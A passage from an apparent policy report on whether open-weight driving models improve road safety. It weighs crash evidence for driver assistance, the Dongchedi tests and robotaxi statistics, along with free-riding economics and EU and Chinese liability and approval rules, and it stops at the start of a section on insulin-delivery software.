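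A deployer who copies this method will overestimate the benefit of automatic braking if the braking makes a car more likely to be hit from behind, as the added emergency brake did in the AlpaSim tests, because a higher number of times struck makes the system look better. The data also don't show whether the driver had left the system on, only whether the factory installed it.

Other features reduced crashes by much less. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by 8.5% (interval 3.6% to 13.2%). Lane-departure warnings alone had no clear effect on crashes in which a single car left the road, and adding lane-keeping assistance reduced these crashes by about 5%. A deployer who relies on a factory emergency brake to make up for a weak driving model therefore has much better evidence that the brake reduces rear-end crashes than that it reduces crashes with pedestrians.

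PARTS provides little evidence about price because it keeps the carmakers anonymous and cannot separate camera-only systems from those that also have radar. Braking was less effective in full-size pickups, which are seldom cheap, and in vehicles sold to fleets. The studies do show that closed systems from competing companies improved over several model years.

### A closed supplier that reaches cheap cars

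European rules have required automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance on new cars since 2024, so even the cheapest models need a perception system. Many carmakers buy one from Mobileye, whose chips are in well over 100 million vehicles. The basic version, for a single front camera, has cost carmakers roughly $50 in recent years, and versions with cameras all around the car cost many times that.

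A cheap car can therefore benefit from a closed-weight perception model that sales of expensive cars helped to fund. This weakens the claim that cheap vehicles need open weights to get good perception, at least for large carmakers. But a company that builds forty delivery robots may have trouble getting a contract with Mobileye, and it cannot retrain Mobileye's model for pavements. Open weights probably make the most difference to companies like this.

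The ideal evidence would be crash rates for cheap and expensive cars with the same Mobileye version. The PARTS data may well contain such cars, since Ford and General Motors have both been Mobileye customers, but the studies do not identify suppliers.

### The Dongchedi test

In July 2025 Dongchedi, a Chinese car platform backed by ByteDance, closed real roads and ran dozens of cars through staged emergencies with driver assistance switched on. The carmakers' software was closed, although some brands shared a supplier. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes the six motorway scenarios:

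- The car ahead changes lane suddenly and reveals a stopped vehicle.
- Roadworks close the lane at short notice.
- At night, roadworks force a merge beside a truck that sticks out into the lane.
- At night, an unlit car stands across two lanes, as if after a crash.
- A vehicle joins from a slip road and cuts across in front.
- A boar runs across the road.

Dongchedi tested 26 of the 36 cars in nine city scenarios, according to Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*. In one, 11 cars hit child mannequins that ran out from behind two scooters. In another, 62% of the cars failed when a scooter changed lanes in front of them.

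*Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports an average pass rate of 35.74% over all scenarios. Fifteen models passed none of the six motorway scenarios. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X each passed five, and no other car passed more than three. In the nine city scenarios, the Model X passed eight and the Model 3 passed five. Toyota's bZ3X, which sells for around ¥140,000 (about $20,000), passed seven, more than many cars at several times the price.

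Each car attempted each scenario once. If all 36 cars were equally good, with a 36% chance of passing any motorway scenario, about 31% would pass at most one of the six and 37% would pass at least three. Most of the differences in the middle of the ranking are therefore weak evidence that one car is better than another. About one car would pass five or more by luck. Two cars did, both of them Teslas, so luck is an unlikely explanation for Tesla's lead.

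The tests had other problems besides chance. Some cars missed scenarios because of damage, and Dongchedi sent only the best car of each brand into some of the harder ones. Luo also reports complaints that the organisers controlled conditions poorly, and allegations of human interference and blocked sensors. The tests included no heavy rain or fog, where lidar and radar should help most. Dongchedi replied that the results apply only to the specific scenarios and do not represent a system's overall ability.

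Like scores in simulated scenarios, these pass rates don't measure how often cars crash on the road. The test also left out the supervising driver, who might have braked in time. But the results show that many systems on sale in 2025 depended heavily on that driver.

### The same software in different cars

Within the Dongchedi test, a few cars came from the same software family. The motorway totals below are from TeslaMagz, a Tesla fan site.

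| Software developer | Car | Motorway scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Aito M7 (cheapest of the three) | 2 of 5 |
| Huawei | Aito M8 | 1 of 5 |
| Huawei | Aito M9 (most expensive) | 3 of 6 |
| BYD | Seagull (BYD's cheapest car) | 1 of 4 |
| BYD | Han L | 0 of 5 |
| BYD | Denza Z9 GT (luxury brand) | 3 of 6 |
| Xpeng | G6, with lidar | 3 of 6 |
| Xpeng | P7+, without lidar | 0 of 4 |
| Tesla | Model 3 | 5 of 6 |
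| Tesla | Model X (much more expensive) | 5 of 6 |

The most expensive Huawei and BYD cars did best in their families, but the cheapest ones beat the mid-priced ones. The M9 has Aito's most sophisticated system but failed the roadworks scenario with the truck, which the M7 passed. Cars in a family may also run different software versions, so even these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the sensors.

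The closest thing to a test of lidar is a comparison between Xpeng's G6, which has it, and Xpeng's P7+, which doesn't, since the two cars cost about the same. TechNode (2025) also reports that the G6 did much better and that the P7+ was among the least reliable models. But if lidar made no difference and all ten runs were equally hard, the G6 would still have a one-in-six chance of getting all three passes. The Leapmotor C10 has lidar but still drove into the back of a truck at night, and Tesla got the best results with cameras alone.

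The two Teslas have similar equipment, but Frandroid's *Voici le plus grand comparatif automobile jamais réalisé* reports that only the Model X has a camera in its front bumper. This could explain why only the Model X avoided the boar, but not why it drove into the roadworks that the Model 3 recognised. Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025) reports that Tesla charges about $9,000 for its software, while BYD and Xiaomi include theirs in the price of the car. A rival's low software price is weak evidence of how much it spent on development.

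The city results are more relevant to shared faults, because cars with similar systems tended to behave alike there, even across brands. The Luxeed R7 and the Avatr 12, which both use Huawei's software, finished second and third. Both Teslas clipped the back of the same reversing car, in the only city scenario that the Model X failed. One attempt per car is weak evidence, but the results are what one would expect if cars with the same software share its weaknesses, even at different prices.

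Tesla publishes crash rates by how its cars are driven, not by which onboard computer they have. Rates for each computer could show how much a weaker one reduces safety, because Tesla has sold several generations and runs related versions of its driving software on each. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports that Teslas with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged travel about 6.0 million miles per collision serious enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint, compared with 2.0 million when people drive by hand with the safety aids active. The cars are similar, but drivers choose where to engage the system and intervene when it goes wrong, so the two rates don't isolate the software's effect on safety.

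### Tesla's robotaxis and fleets with more sensors

Tesla's driverless taxis rely on cameras, while Waymo's also have lidar and radar. Both companies keep their software closed. At first sight, Tesla's crash rate is higher, as we would expect if the extra sensors reduce crashes.

In February 2026, Fortune (2026) counted 14 Tesla robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin. This was about four times the human rate based on Tesla's figure of a minor collision every 229,000 miles, and about eight times based on an estimate of a crash every 500,000 miles, which Fortune attributes to NHTSA. An employee was on board as a safety monitor during that period. Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, compiles the later crash reports.

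| Tesla robotaxis | Miles | Reported crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| With safety monitors, to mid-January 2026 | about 800,000 | 14 | about 17.5 |
| Driverless, 22 January to end of September 2026 | nearly 2 million | 24 | about 12 |

The counts are so small that the difference between the rows could be due to chance, so they don't show that the cars became safer when the monitors left.

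Comparing either row with human drivers is harder than Fortune's ratios suggest. Across all 43 robotaxi reports, the median speed just before the crash was 1 mph, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). One car drove into a flooded pothole, and a pickup rear-ended another robotaxi that had stopped in traffic. Tesla released its full accounts of 17 earlier incidents in May, and *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) found mostly low-speed events such as scraped kerbs and clipped mirrors. People rarely report scraping a kerb. Tesla's own benchmark also leaves such events out, because it counts a collision only if an airbag goes off or the car's speed changes abruptly by at least 8 km/h.

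Injury crashes allow a fairer comparison. Motorhead lists one in the driverless miles through the end of September, or about 0.5 per million miles. With a single event, the true rate could be from almost zero to about 2.8 per million. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is well within that range, so the injury data cannot show whether cameras alone are worse or just as good.

Tesla claims that its robotaxis injured nobody in 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) explains that this count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It excludes a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and someone went to hospital. Comparing Tesla's zero with Waymo's rate would be misleading, because Waymo's rate includes crashes regardless of fault.

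The two fleets also differ in how people supervise them. A remote employee was steering the car in five of Tesla's crashes, including three since the monitors left. Motorhead found no crashes with a remote employee steering in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another driverless taxi company. The five Tesla crashes were human errors, but in four of them the car had stopped or could not continue without help. Remote drivers may also have prevented crashes that the software would have caused.

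Location also matters, because about two thirds of Tesla's driverless miles were in Austin, while Waymo's are spread over cities with very different human crash rates. Austin may be unusual even for Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception to the overall result.

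Finally, the mileage is uncertain, because companies do not have to report it. On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total included supervised driving or earlier testing. Dividing the 43 reports by that total gives 4.3 crashes per million miles, about a third of the driverless rate above, partly because the reports stop in September.

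Even with perfect records, comparing Tesla and Waymo would not isolate the effect of their sensors, because the companies also differ in their models, maps, remote staff and years of driverless experience. A better test would run one company's system with and without lidar on the same streets.

### openpilot against factory systems

The best-known independent road test comparing an open driving system with closed ones dates from 2020, when the American organisation Consumer Reports rated 17 carmakers' driver-assistance systems and a comma.ai device running openpilot. The comma.ai device, which cost about $1,000, came first with 78 points out of 100, ahead of Cadillac's Super Cruise with 69 and Tesla's Autopilot with 57.

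The result shows that an open system on cheap hardware could compete with the factory systems of much more expensive cars, but not that openpilot crashed less often. The score combined steering and speed control with ease of use and how well each system kept the driver attentive. openpilot also relied on the car's own brakes, steering and often radar. comma.ai has replaced the driving model many times since, so the score is not reliable evidence about the current version.

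No newer independent road test of openpilot against factory systems has come to light.

### The comparison that is missing

On the day of release, publishing a model's weights does not change how often the same car fails. Any effect on failure rates comes later, as outsiders repair the model, deployers alter it, some deployers miss corrections, and new companies start using it. A study measuring the effect of open release would therefore have to follow vehicles for several years.

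In the ideal version, one publisher would supply the same model openly to some deployers and under contract to others, with cheap and expensive vehicles in both groups and similar roads and supervision. The difference that matters would be

(open rate − closed rate, cheap vehicles) − (open rate − closed rate, expensive vehicles)

A negative result would mean that open release helped cheap vehicles more than expensive ones, or harmed them less. If vehicles running closed models had 1 injury crash per million miles, the study would need about 350 million miles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction within one price class. Detecting a halving would take about 47 million. NVIDIA, which already supplies both open and closed software, is probably closest to being able to organise such a study.

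Researchers could start a more modest comparison now, between openpilot and factory driver assistance in the same model of car, since openpilot runs on hundreds of models that already have factory assistance. They would have to account for the fact that people who install openpilot are enthusiasts and may drive differently. The PARTS method would miss these installations because it identifies equipment from factory records, and owners add openpilot later. comma.ai or an insurer would have to supply a list of cars with openpilot. Neither comparison appears to have been published, so the effect of open release on road crash rates remains unmeasured for both cheap and expensive vehicles.

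## Who uses a free model and what they spend on safety

Even reliable crash rates for cheap and expensive vehicles would not be enough to show whether sharing models makes roads safer, because a free model also changes how many miles each kind of vehicle drives and may change how much their makers spend on testing.

### Adding up the crashes

The earlier invented example of cheap and expensive deployments counted only crashes by automated vehicles. With human drivers included,

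total crashes = cheap miles × cheap rate + expensive miles × expensive rate + human miles × human rate

Suppose automated vehicles and human drivers together cover 1 billion miles a year. Then someone publishes a good driving model, and cheap automated vehicles replace human drivers for 400 million of those miles.

| Invented figures (million miles, at crashes per million miles) | Cheap automated | Expensive automated | Human | Total crashes |
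|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 at 4 | 100 at 1 | 800 at 3 | 2,900 |
| After, if the cheap rate falls to 3.5 | 500 at 3.5 | 100 at 1 | 400 at 3 | 3,050 |
| After, if the cheap rate falls to 2.5 | 500 at 2.5 | 100 at 1 | 400 at 3 | 2,550 |

If cheap vehicles have a crash rate of 3.5, there are 150 more crashes, because these vehicles are still more dangerous than the human drivers they replace, though safer than earlier cheap vehicles. The total would rise to 3,000 even if the crash rate also fell to 0.9 for expensive vehicles and 2.9 for human drivers.

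The total stays at 2,900 if

500 × cheap rate + 100 × 1 + 400 × 3 = 2,900

which gives a cheap rate of 3.2. Anyone who expects the free model to reduce crashes in this example has to believe that cheap vehicles will average less than 3.2, and anyone who expects more crashes has to believe that they will average more.

That average covers both the vehicles already on the road and those that arrived with the free model. If the model halves the rate of the old cheap vehicles, from 4 to 2, the newcomers can have a rate of up to 3.5 before the total rises. If the model doesn't improve the old ones, the newcomers' rate can be at most 3, the same as that of human drivers. Newcomers drive four fifths of the cheap vehicles' miles in this example, so evidence that a shared model improves existing vehicles isn't enough to show that the total won't rise.

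### Whose driving the new vehicles replace

The break-even rate also depends on what would have happened to those 400 million miles otherwise.

| Invented example: the 400 million new cheap miles replace | Break-even cheap rate |
|---|---|
| Average human drivers, at 3 | 3.2 |
| Careful human drivers, at 2 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous human drivers, at 4 | 4.0 |
| 300 million average human miles and 100 million expensive automated miles | 2.8 |
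| 300 million average human miles, with 100 million miles of new trips | 2.6 |

A cheap robotaxi that mainly carries people home from bars may replace some very dangerous driving, so it could reduce crashes even with a mediocre model. A cheap delivery van replaces a professional driver, who is probably safer than average. It may also make deliveries cheap enough that people order more, which adds trips. If cheap robotaxis undercut a company with a record like Waymo's, they replace vehicles that are considerably safer than human drivers.

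If the cheap new vehicles had a crash rate of 2.5, they would reduce crashes in four of the five rows but increase them in the row where they replace careful drivers. A study that measured their crash rate perfectly could still reach the wrong conclusion by comparing it with the average driver's.

### Who can enter the market

NVIDIA says open weights make development economically viable because companies can build on the model's abilities instead of training each one from scratch. The Next Web noted that Alpamayo 2 Super suits well-resourced developers better than hobbyists, but Alpamayo 2 Edge and the retrained openpilot show that a newcomer can use far less hardware.

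A newcomer still has to pay for vehicles, cameras and insurance, but it can put a van on the road with very little testing unless a law, a customer or an insurer prevents it. So the crash rate of newcomers depends heavily on how much they choose to spend on safety and how much they expect others to spend.

### Reliability as joint work

In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the analysis behind Anderson's point about free-riding, Varian treats reliability as something that several parties produce together. Each party chooses an effort x that costs it c per unit, and it gains v if the system works. It tries to maximise

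P(F) × v − c × x

where P is the probability that the system works and F combines everyone's efforts. F can be the sum of the efforts (total effort), the smallest of them (weakest link) or the largest (best effort, which Varian calls "best shot").

To put numbers on this, suppose the probability of failure is e^(−F), so that each unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. A party working alone stops when one more unit would cost more than it gains, which happens when

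probability of failure = c ÷ v

If a failure would cost the party 100 times as much as a unit of effort, it stops at 1%.

The search for faults in published weights is close to the total-effort case, because a mile of testing helps in much the same way whoever drives it. Ten deployers with the same stakes would together stop testing at 1%, just as one would alone, because none of them would gain enough from going further. But a failure harms all ten, so the best level for the group would be 0.1%.

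If the deployers differ, Varian's result is that the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others do nothing. A large robotaxi operator might test the model thoroughly while forty small companies wait for its findings. Those companies would benefit from the operator's work on junctions in Los Angeles, but that work wouldn't help them at their own snowy level crossings. The operator may also end up doing the work because it has the most to lose, even though the publisher could find the same faults more cheaply because it has the training data.

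Repairs are closer to the best-effort case. Ten companies may each write a correction for the same fault, but everyone will want the best one, so the other nine add little. Varian finds that, as in the total-effort case, one party does the work but does too little of it. Free-riding has an advantage here because it avoids nine wasted repairs.

The weakest-link case fits the parts of a single vehicle. If the deployer mounts the camera at the wrong angle, better weights from the publisher may not help. Suppose nine parties would each stop spending on safety at a failure probability of 1%, and a tenth, with higher costs or less to lose, would stop at 5%. The system ends up at 5%, because the other nine have no reason to do more than the tenth. Adding parties with different costs makes a weakest-link system less reliable on average, because the party willing to do the least sets the level, but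 it makes a total-effort system more reliable, because the party willing to do the most sets it.

A badly tested van does not cause a competitor's van to crash, so separate fleets do not depend on each other's testing the way parts of a single system do. They would depend on it more if a single terrible crash would lead a regulator to suspend every company that uses the model.

### When the publisher acts first

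A publisher releases its model before the deployers decide how much to test it, and Varian shows that choosing effort in turn, rather than at the same time, can make a system less reliable. Suppose reliability depends on the combined effort of the publisher and one deployer. A failure would cost the publisher 100 and the deployer 50, and each unit of effort costs either of them 1. If they choose at the same time, the publisher does all the testing and stops when the probability of failure falls to 1%.

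If the publisher goes first, it can do nothing and rely on the deployer, who will stop testing at a failure probability of 2%. The publisher's expected loss from failures is then 1 unit higher, but it saves 4.6 units of effort. It would do the testing itself only if it expected the deployer to accept a failure probability above 5.6%.

In this example, a publisher has less reason to test its model when it knows that the deployers are careful. Varian shows more generally that total-effort systems are never more reliable when the parties act in turn than when they act at the same time. Concern for its reputation raises a real publisher's v, but the publisher may still prefer to leave the testing to others.

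### A developer and a specialist who share revenue

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds revenue and legal minimums to a similar sequence. It extends an earlier model of fine-tuning in which the companies could improve only one quality and faced no rules. The paper is about general-purpose AI, but the two companies in its model correspond roughly to a publisher and a deployer.

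A general developer builds a model and brings its safety from zero to a level β₀. A specialist adapts the model and brings its safety to β₁. Revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and the companies divide it in shares they have agreed beforehand. Each pays for its own improvement, and an improvement twice as large costs four times as much. If δ is the developer's share of revenue,

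developer's profit = δ × r × β₁ − c₀ × β₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ) × r × β₁ − c₁ × (β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs. Either company can withdraw, and then both earn nothing. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, for the specialist's product or for both.

The simplest version sets r, c₀ and c₁ to 1. The table shows what happens if the companies also divide the revenue equally.

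| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25, for a total safety level of 0.5. If the law requires the specialist to bring the product to 0.38, the developer stops spending on safety because it knows the product will reach that level anyway. The specialist then contributes all 0.38, and the final level is almost a quarter lower than with no rule. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this way. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, and one slightly above 0.5 raises safety.

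Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak safety minimum for the specialist alone will lower safety however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The proof assumes that safety is the only quality they can improve. They also solved almost 50,000 numerical cases in which the companies invest in performance as well, and again found that weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist can lower safety. In a further set of cases with a minimum for the specialist only, the developer invested only in performance and left safety to the specialist. Similarly, a model's publisher might concentrate on benchmark scores while vehicle makers work to pass safety tests.

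Suitable legal minimums for both companies can raise safety and increase both companies' profits. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each company earns a third more. The companies could not achieve this with a promise, because the specialist would earn more by cutting its effort after the developer had done its part. A legal minimum makes the promise credible, which may be why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

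The economic model fits a free driving model only loosely. NVIDIA takes no agreed share of a deployer's revenue, but it sells more chips if deployers succeed, which is a little like having a small δ. The range of rules that backfire is narrower when δ is small. When δ is zero, the developer in the economic model spends nothing on safety, so a rule for deployers can't make it spend less. The economic model also assumes that safer products earn more, but someone who hires the cheapest delivery van may not know how safe it is. The specialist in the economic model can only add to the developer's safety, whereas a deployer who prunes a driving model badly can reduce it.

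Laufer and colleagues mention a related 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, in which competing specialists enter the market over time. Xu and colleagues found that openness itself can backfire. Their setting resembles the market around a free driving model, with its many newcomers, more closely than the setting with a single specialist does.

### Whether savings on training pay for testing

A free model could also increase the effort put into safety, because a company that no longer has to train its own model can spend the money on tests, sensors and independent safety layers.

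Suppose an established maker has $20 million a year for its driving software and spends $15 million on training and $5 million on testing. If it starts from a free model instead, adapting the model costs $3 million, which leaves $17 million for testing. If its failure rate is inversely proportional to the amount of testing, as in Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, the rate drops to 29% of what it was.

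But the free model may also attract nine newcomers with $4 million each, of which $1 million is left for testing after they adapt the model. The established maker's testing budget has more than tripled, while the average testing budget per company has fallen from $5 million to $2.6 million. (All these figures are invented.) The newcomers are better off than this average suggests if the established maker shares the faults it finds, since many of those faults will also be in the newcomers' vehicles.

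The established maker may not spend its savings on testing. A company that can borrow money has reason to test until another dollar of testing prevents less than a dollar of losses. Cheaper training does not change that calculation, so the savings would go to shareholders or into lower prices. Savings are more likely to go to testing at a company that wanted to test more but could not raise the money, as may well be true of many start-ups.

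A better starting model can even lead a company to test less. In the earlier example, a company stops testing when its failure probability reaches c ÷ v, wherever it started. If the free model has half the risk of the company's old one, the company does less testing and ends at the same 1%, so the better model saves money but prevents no crashes. This extreme result assumes that the company can remove any risk by testing. A free model would still help with dangers that a small company could never have found by itself.

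NVIDIA's argument is about cost, and it does not show what companies do with the money they save. To find out, researchers would need the companies' testing budgets from before and after they adopted a shared model.

### Deploying before vehicles are nearly perfect

Someone who expects newcomers' vehicles to improve quickly might accept a poor crash rate at first. RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known case for early deployment in *The Enemy of Good*, a study of self-driving cars in general. They compared allowing automated vehicles on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

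RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises the results of 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran with different assumptions about how fast people adopt the vehicles, how fast the vehicles improve and how much people drive. Early deployment saved more lives than waiting in the short term in most scenarios, and waiting never saved more lives in the long term.

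In one scenario, Americans can buy self-driving cars starting in 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than human drivers. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. By 2070, they save 1.1 million lives. In another scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. People trust the cars more and adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

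The argument assumes that the cars become safer with driving experience. With an open model, that depends on deployers reporting failures and installing corrections. Suppose the cheap vehicles in this section's opening example enter with a crash rate of 3.5, which falls by 0.2 each year. They cause 150 additional crashes in the first year and 50 in the second, then prevent 50 in the third and 150 in the fourth. After four years, the total number of crashes is the same as it would have been without them, and it is lower from then on. If the vehicles never improve, they cause 150 additional crashes every year.

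A vehicle with a rate of 3.5 would not meet Kalra and Groves's lower threshold of 10% safer than the average human driver. In that example, the threshold means a rate of 2.7, which would cut total crashes from 2,900 to 2,650. Their study therefore doesn't support admitting cheap vehicles that are more dangerous than human drivers in the hope that the vehicles will improve. Even the 10% threshold is not complete protection, because a rate of 2.7 raises the total to 2,950 if 100 million of the new miles are additional trips.

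Kalra and Groves acknowledge that there is no accepted way to show that a car has reached a given level of safety, so a regulator might struggle to apply either threshold. Kalra also warned that public anger over a crash could stop the whole industry, and thought the right time to deploy cars was probably when their safety was somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver's and nearly perfect. A low-budget newcomer could cause such a crash and delay much safer vehicles from other companies.

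RAND discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a company that develops automated vehicles, and says that neither he nor his employers influenced the report. The report's conclusion follows fairly directly from its assumptions about improvement, so those assumptions deserve more scrutiny than the funding.

A regulator could also go beyond the two policies by both requiring confidence bootstrapping from each newcomer and limiting the combined size of the fleets that use one model.

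### Who pays when a free component fails

Legal liability can give companies a reason to test even if they would rather rely on others to do it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, whether or not they were careless, and explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products.

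The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a product it sells, the manufacturer is liable for the software's defects and the developer is not. Suppose a company sells a delivery van with a model that a university group gave away, and the van injures a child because the model failed to detect her. The company has to compensate her even though it paid nothing for the model and did not help train it.

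If the publisher acted commercially, it can be liable as the maker of a defective component, and the child can claim the full amount from either company. Courts will have to decide whether NVIDIA's free weights count as commercial, given its chip business, and whether weights count as open-source software if the training data are private.

The directive helps injured people who can't analyse a neural network. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be sound, the court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury. A deployer therefore can't count on avoiding liability because its model is hard to analyse.

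According to Varian's analysis, in the total-effort case the party that can prevent failures most cheaply should bear the costs a failure imposes on others. For a fault in the weights, that party is often the publisher, who can correct it once for everybody. The exemption for non-commercial software puts those costs on the vehicle maker instead. This is practical because volunteers might stop publishing if they risked paying for every crash, but it leaves non-commercial publishers with little financial reason to look for faults.

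Weakest-link systems need a different rule. If one party always pays for failures, the other is fully compensated and has no reason to be careful, and its carelessness is enough to make the system fail. Varian shows that a negligence rule works better. A court sets a level of due care, and only a party that falls short of it pays. The court could use an official vehicle standard as evidence of what due care requires.

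Liability also has less influence on a company with few assets. A start-up with $2 million can't pay $10 million in damages for an injury, so it has less reason than a large carmaker to prevent one. In Europe, compulsory motor insurance protects the victim, and an insurer could charge a poorly tested fleet more. But the insurer needs crash data to set a fair price, and a new fleet doesn't have that data yet.

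When driver assistance fails, the driver may be held liable. China's Supreme People's Court made clear in February 2026 that drivers remain responsible for safety after they switch on driver assistance, according to headlines in 每日经济新闻 (2026). The case concerned a drunk man who had switched the system on and gone to sleep in the passenger seat. The rule gives drivers a strong reason to pay attention, but gives the company that chose the model less reason to improve it.

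### Vehicle approval in Europe

In the EU, a legal minimum takes effect before anyone is hurt, because a carmaker needs approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans have needed an emergency brake that detects pedestrians and cyclists, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). *New cars* (2026), on the French government's site, explains that equipment that was once optional or limited to certain models is now required on every new car. A company that builds a cheap automated car on a new European vehicle can therefore start with a brake that someone else has developed and tested, although the American evidence suggests that such brakes prevent only a small share of crashes with pedestrians.

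The EU has allowed driverless vehicles onto the market for certain uses since 2022, but only in small series, as Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019* (2026) explains. For ordinary passenger cars, a small series means at most 1,500 of one type a year. The cap limits the harm that one untested newcomer can cause, but not how many newcomers can use the same open-weight model. In January 2026 a committee of member states approved a draft amendment to the approval rules.

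Approval covers the vehicle that the maker intends to sell, but not what an owner adds later. A private owner who installs openpilot or a modified copy of it may therefore never have to show anyone how the car performs with that software. Pavement robots are also generally outside these rules because they are not cars, vans, buses or trucks.

### China's minimum for driver assistance

In July 2026, China issued its first mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems, GB 47955-2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have such a system. The standard sets separate requirements for systems that stay in one lane, those that can change lanes and those that follow a navigation route. Li's *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance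 Systems Released* (2026) reports that assessors use track tests, road tests and documents.

Some of the requirements affect whether a deployer can use cheap hardware. 王 (2026) reports in *L2强标落地* that a car travelling at 80 km/h must recognise a stationary obstacle 120 metres away and slow down in time. If a deployer ran the original Alpamayo 1.5 on a Jetson Thor, with its delay of 3.8 seconds, the car would travel 84 metres before it began to brake. It would need another 35 metres to stop, even with hard braking on a dry road. That would leave about a metre between the car and the obstacle, and a slightly longer delay would cause a collision. A performance test like this can therefore show that a computer is too slow, even if the rules don't specify hardware.

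The standard also requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes at speeds above 10 km/h. The car must prompt drivers who take their hands off the wheel for five seconds, and repeated violations disable the system for at least 30 minutes. A data recorder must store what the system and the car were doing, which should help investigators determine whether a fault lay in the model, the vehicle or the driver's supervision. Car models already in production have until January 2028 to comply, according to 王.

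These duties fall on vehicle makers, much like a minimum safety level that applies only to specialists in the model by Laufer and colleagues. Their result suggests that publishers may leave safety to the vehicle makers if the required level is below what the market would have reached anyway. For the cheapest cars, the required level may well be higher than that, given how many systems failed the Dongchedi tests in 2025. A publisher that wants Chinese carmakers to use its model also has a reason to make sure that cars built with it can pass.

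A separate standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect on 1 July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that these systems must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or tired. In the example at the start of this section, if attentive drivers had a rate of 2 and cheap vehicles matched them, total crashes would fall from 2,900 to 2,300. The standard relies on simulation, track and road tests, an assessment of the company, and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) rather than on a long mileage record.

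### What a minimum costs a small company

In October 2026 four Chinese government agencies proposed further tests for new car models. *China drafts new rules for cars* (2026) reports that the draft requires at least 30,000 km of reliability testing and a full year of testing in hot and cold weather. Global Times' *China proposes tougher vehicle designing, testing rules* (2026) adds that makers would have to test the reliability of their software, and that regulators would reject poorly tested models. The public could comment until 10 November, and the rules would apply to new models from 1 January 2027.

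Such tests are better at finding broken parts than at measuring crash rates. By the rule of three, a car that completes 30,000 km (about 19,000 miles) without a failure could still fail as often as once every 6,200 miles. But the tests would discourage companies from selling a vehicle a few weeks after downloading a model.

Required testing is a fixed cost, so it burdens small companies most. If a year of testing costs $2 million (an invented figure), it adds $20 to the price of each car for a company that sells 100,000 and $20,000 for one that sells 100. Some small companies will give up, and others will buy a tested system from a large supplier. The cheap vehicles that remain should have a lower crash rate, but there will be fewer of them. If the missing vehicles would have replaced dangerous human drivers, the rule also prevents some of the good they could have done.

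## Evidence from insulin delivery and care robots

Medicine has more direct comparisons between open systems and their alternatives than driving does. People with type 1 diabetes have used published software to control their insulin since 2015, and researchers have compared the software with manual dosing and commercial products. In 2026, researchers tested open-weight and closed language models as controllers of a simulated hospital robot.

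### How patients came to build their own insulin controllers

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much can cause severe hypoglycaemia (very low blood glucose), with confusion, seizures or loss of consciousness.

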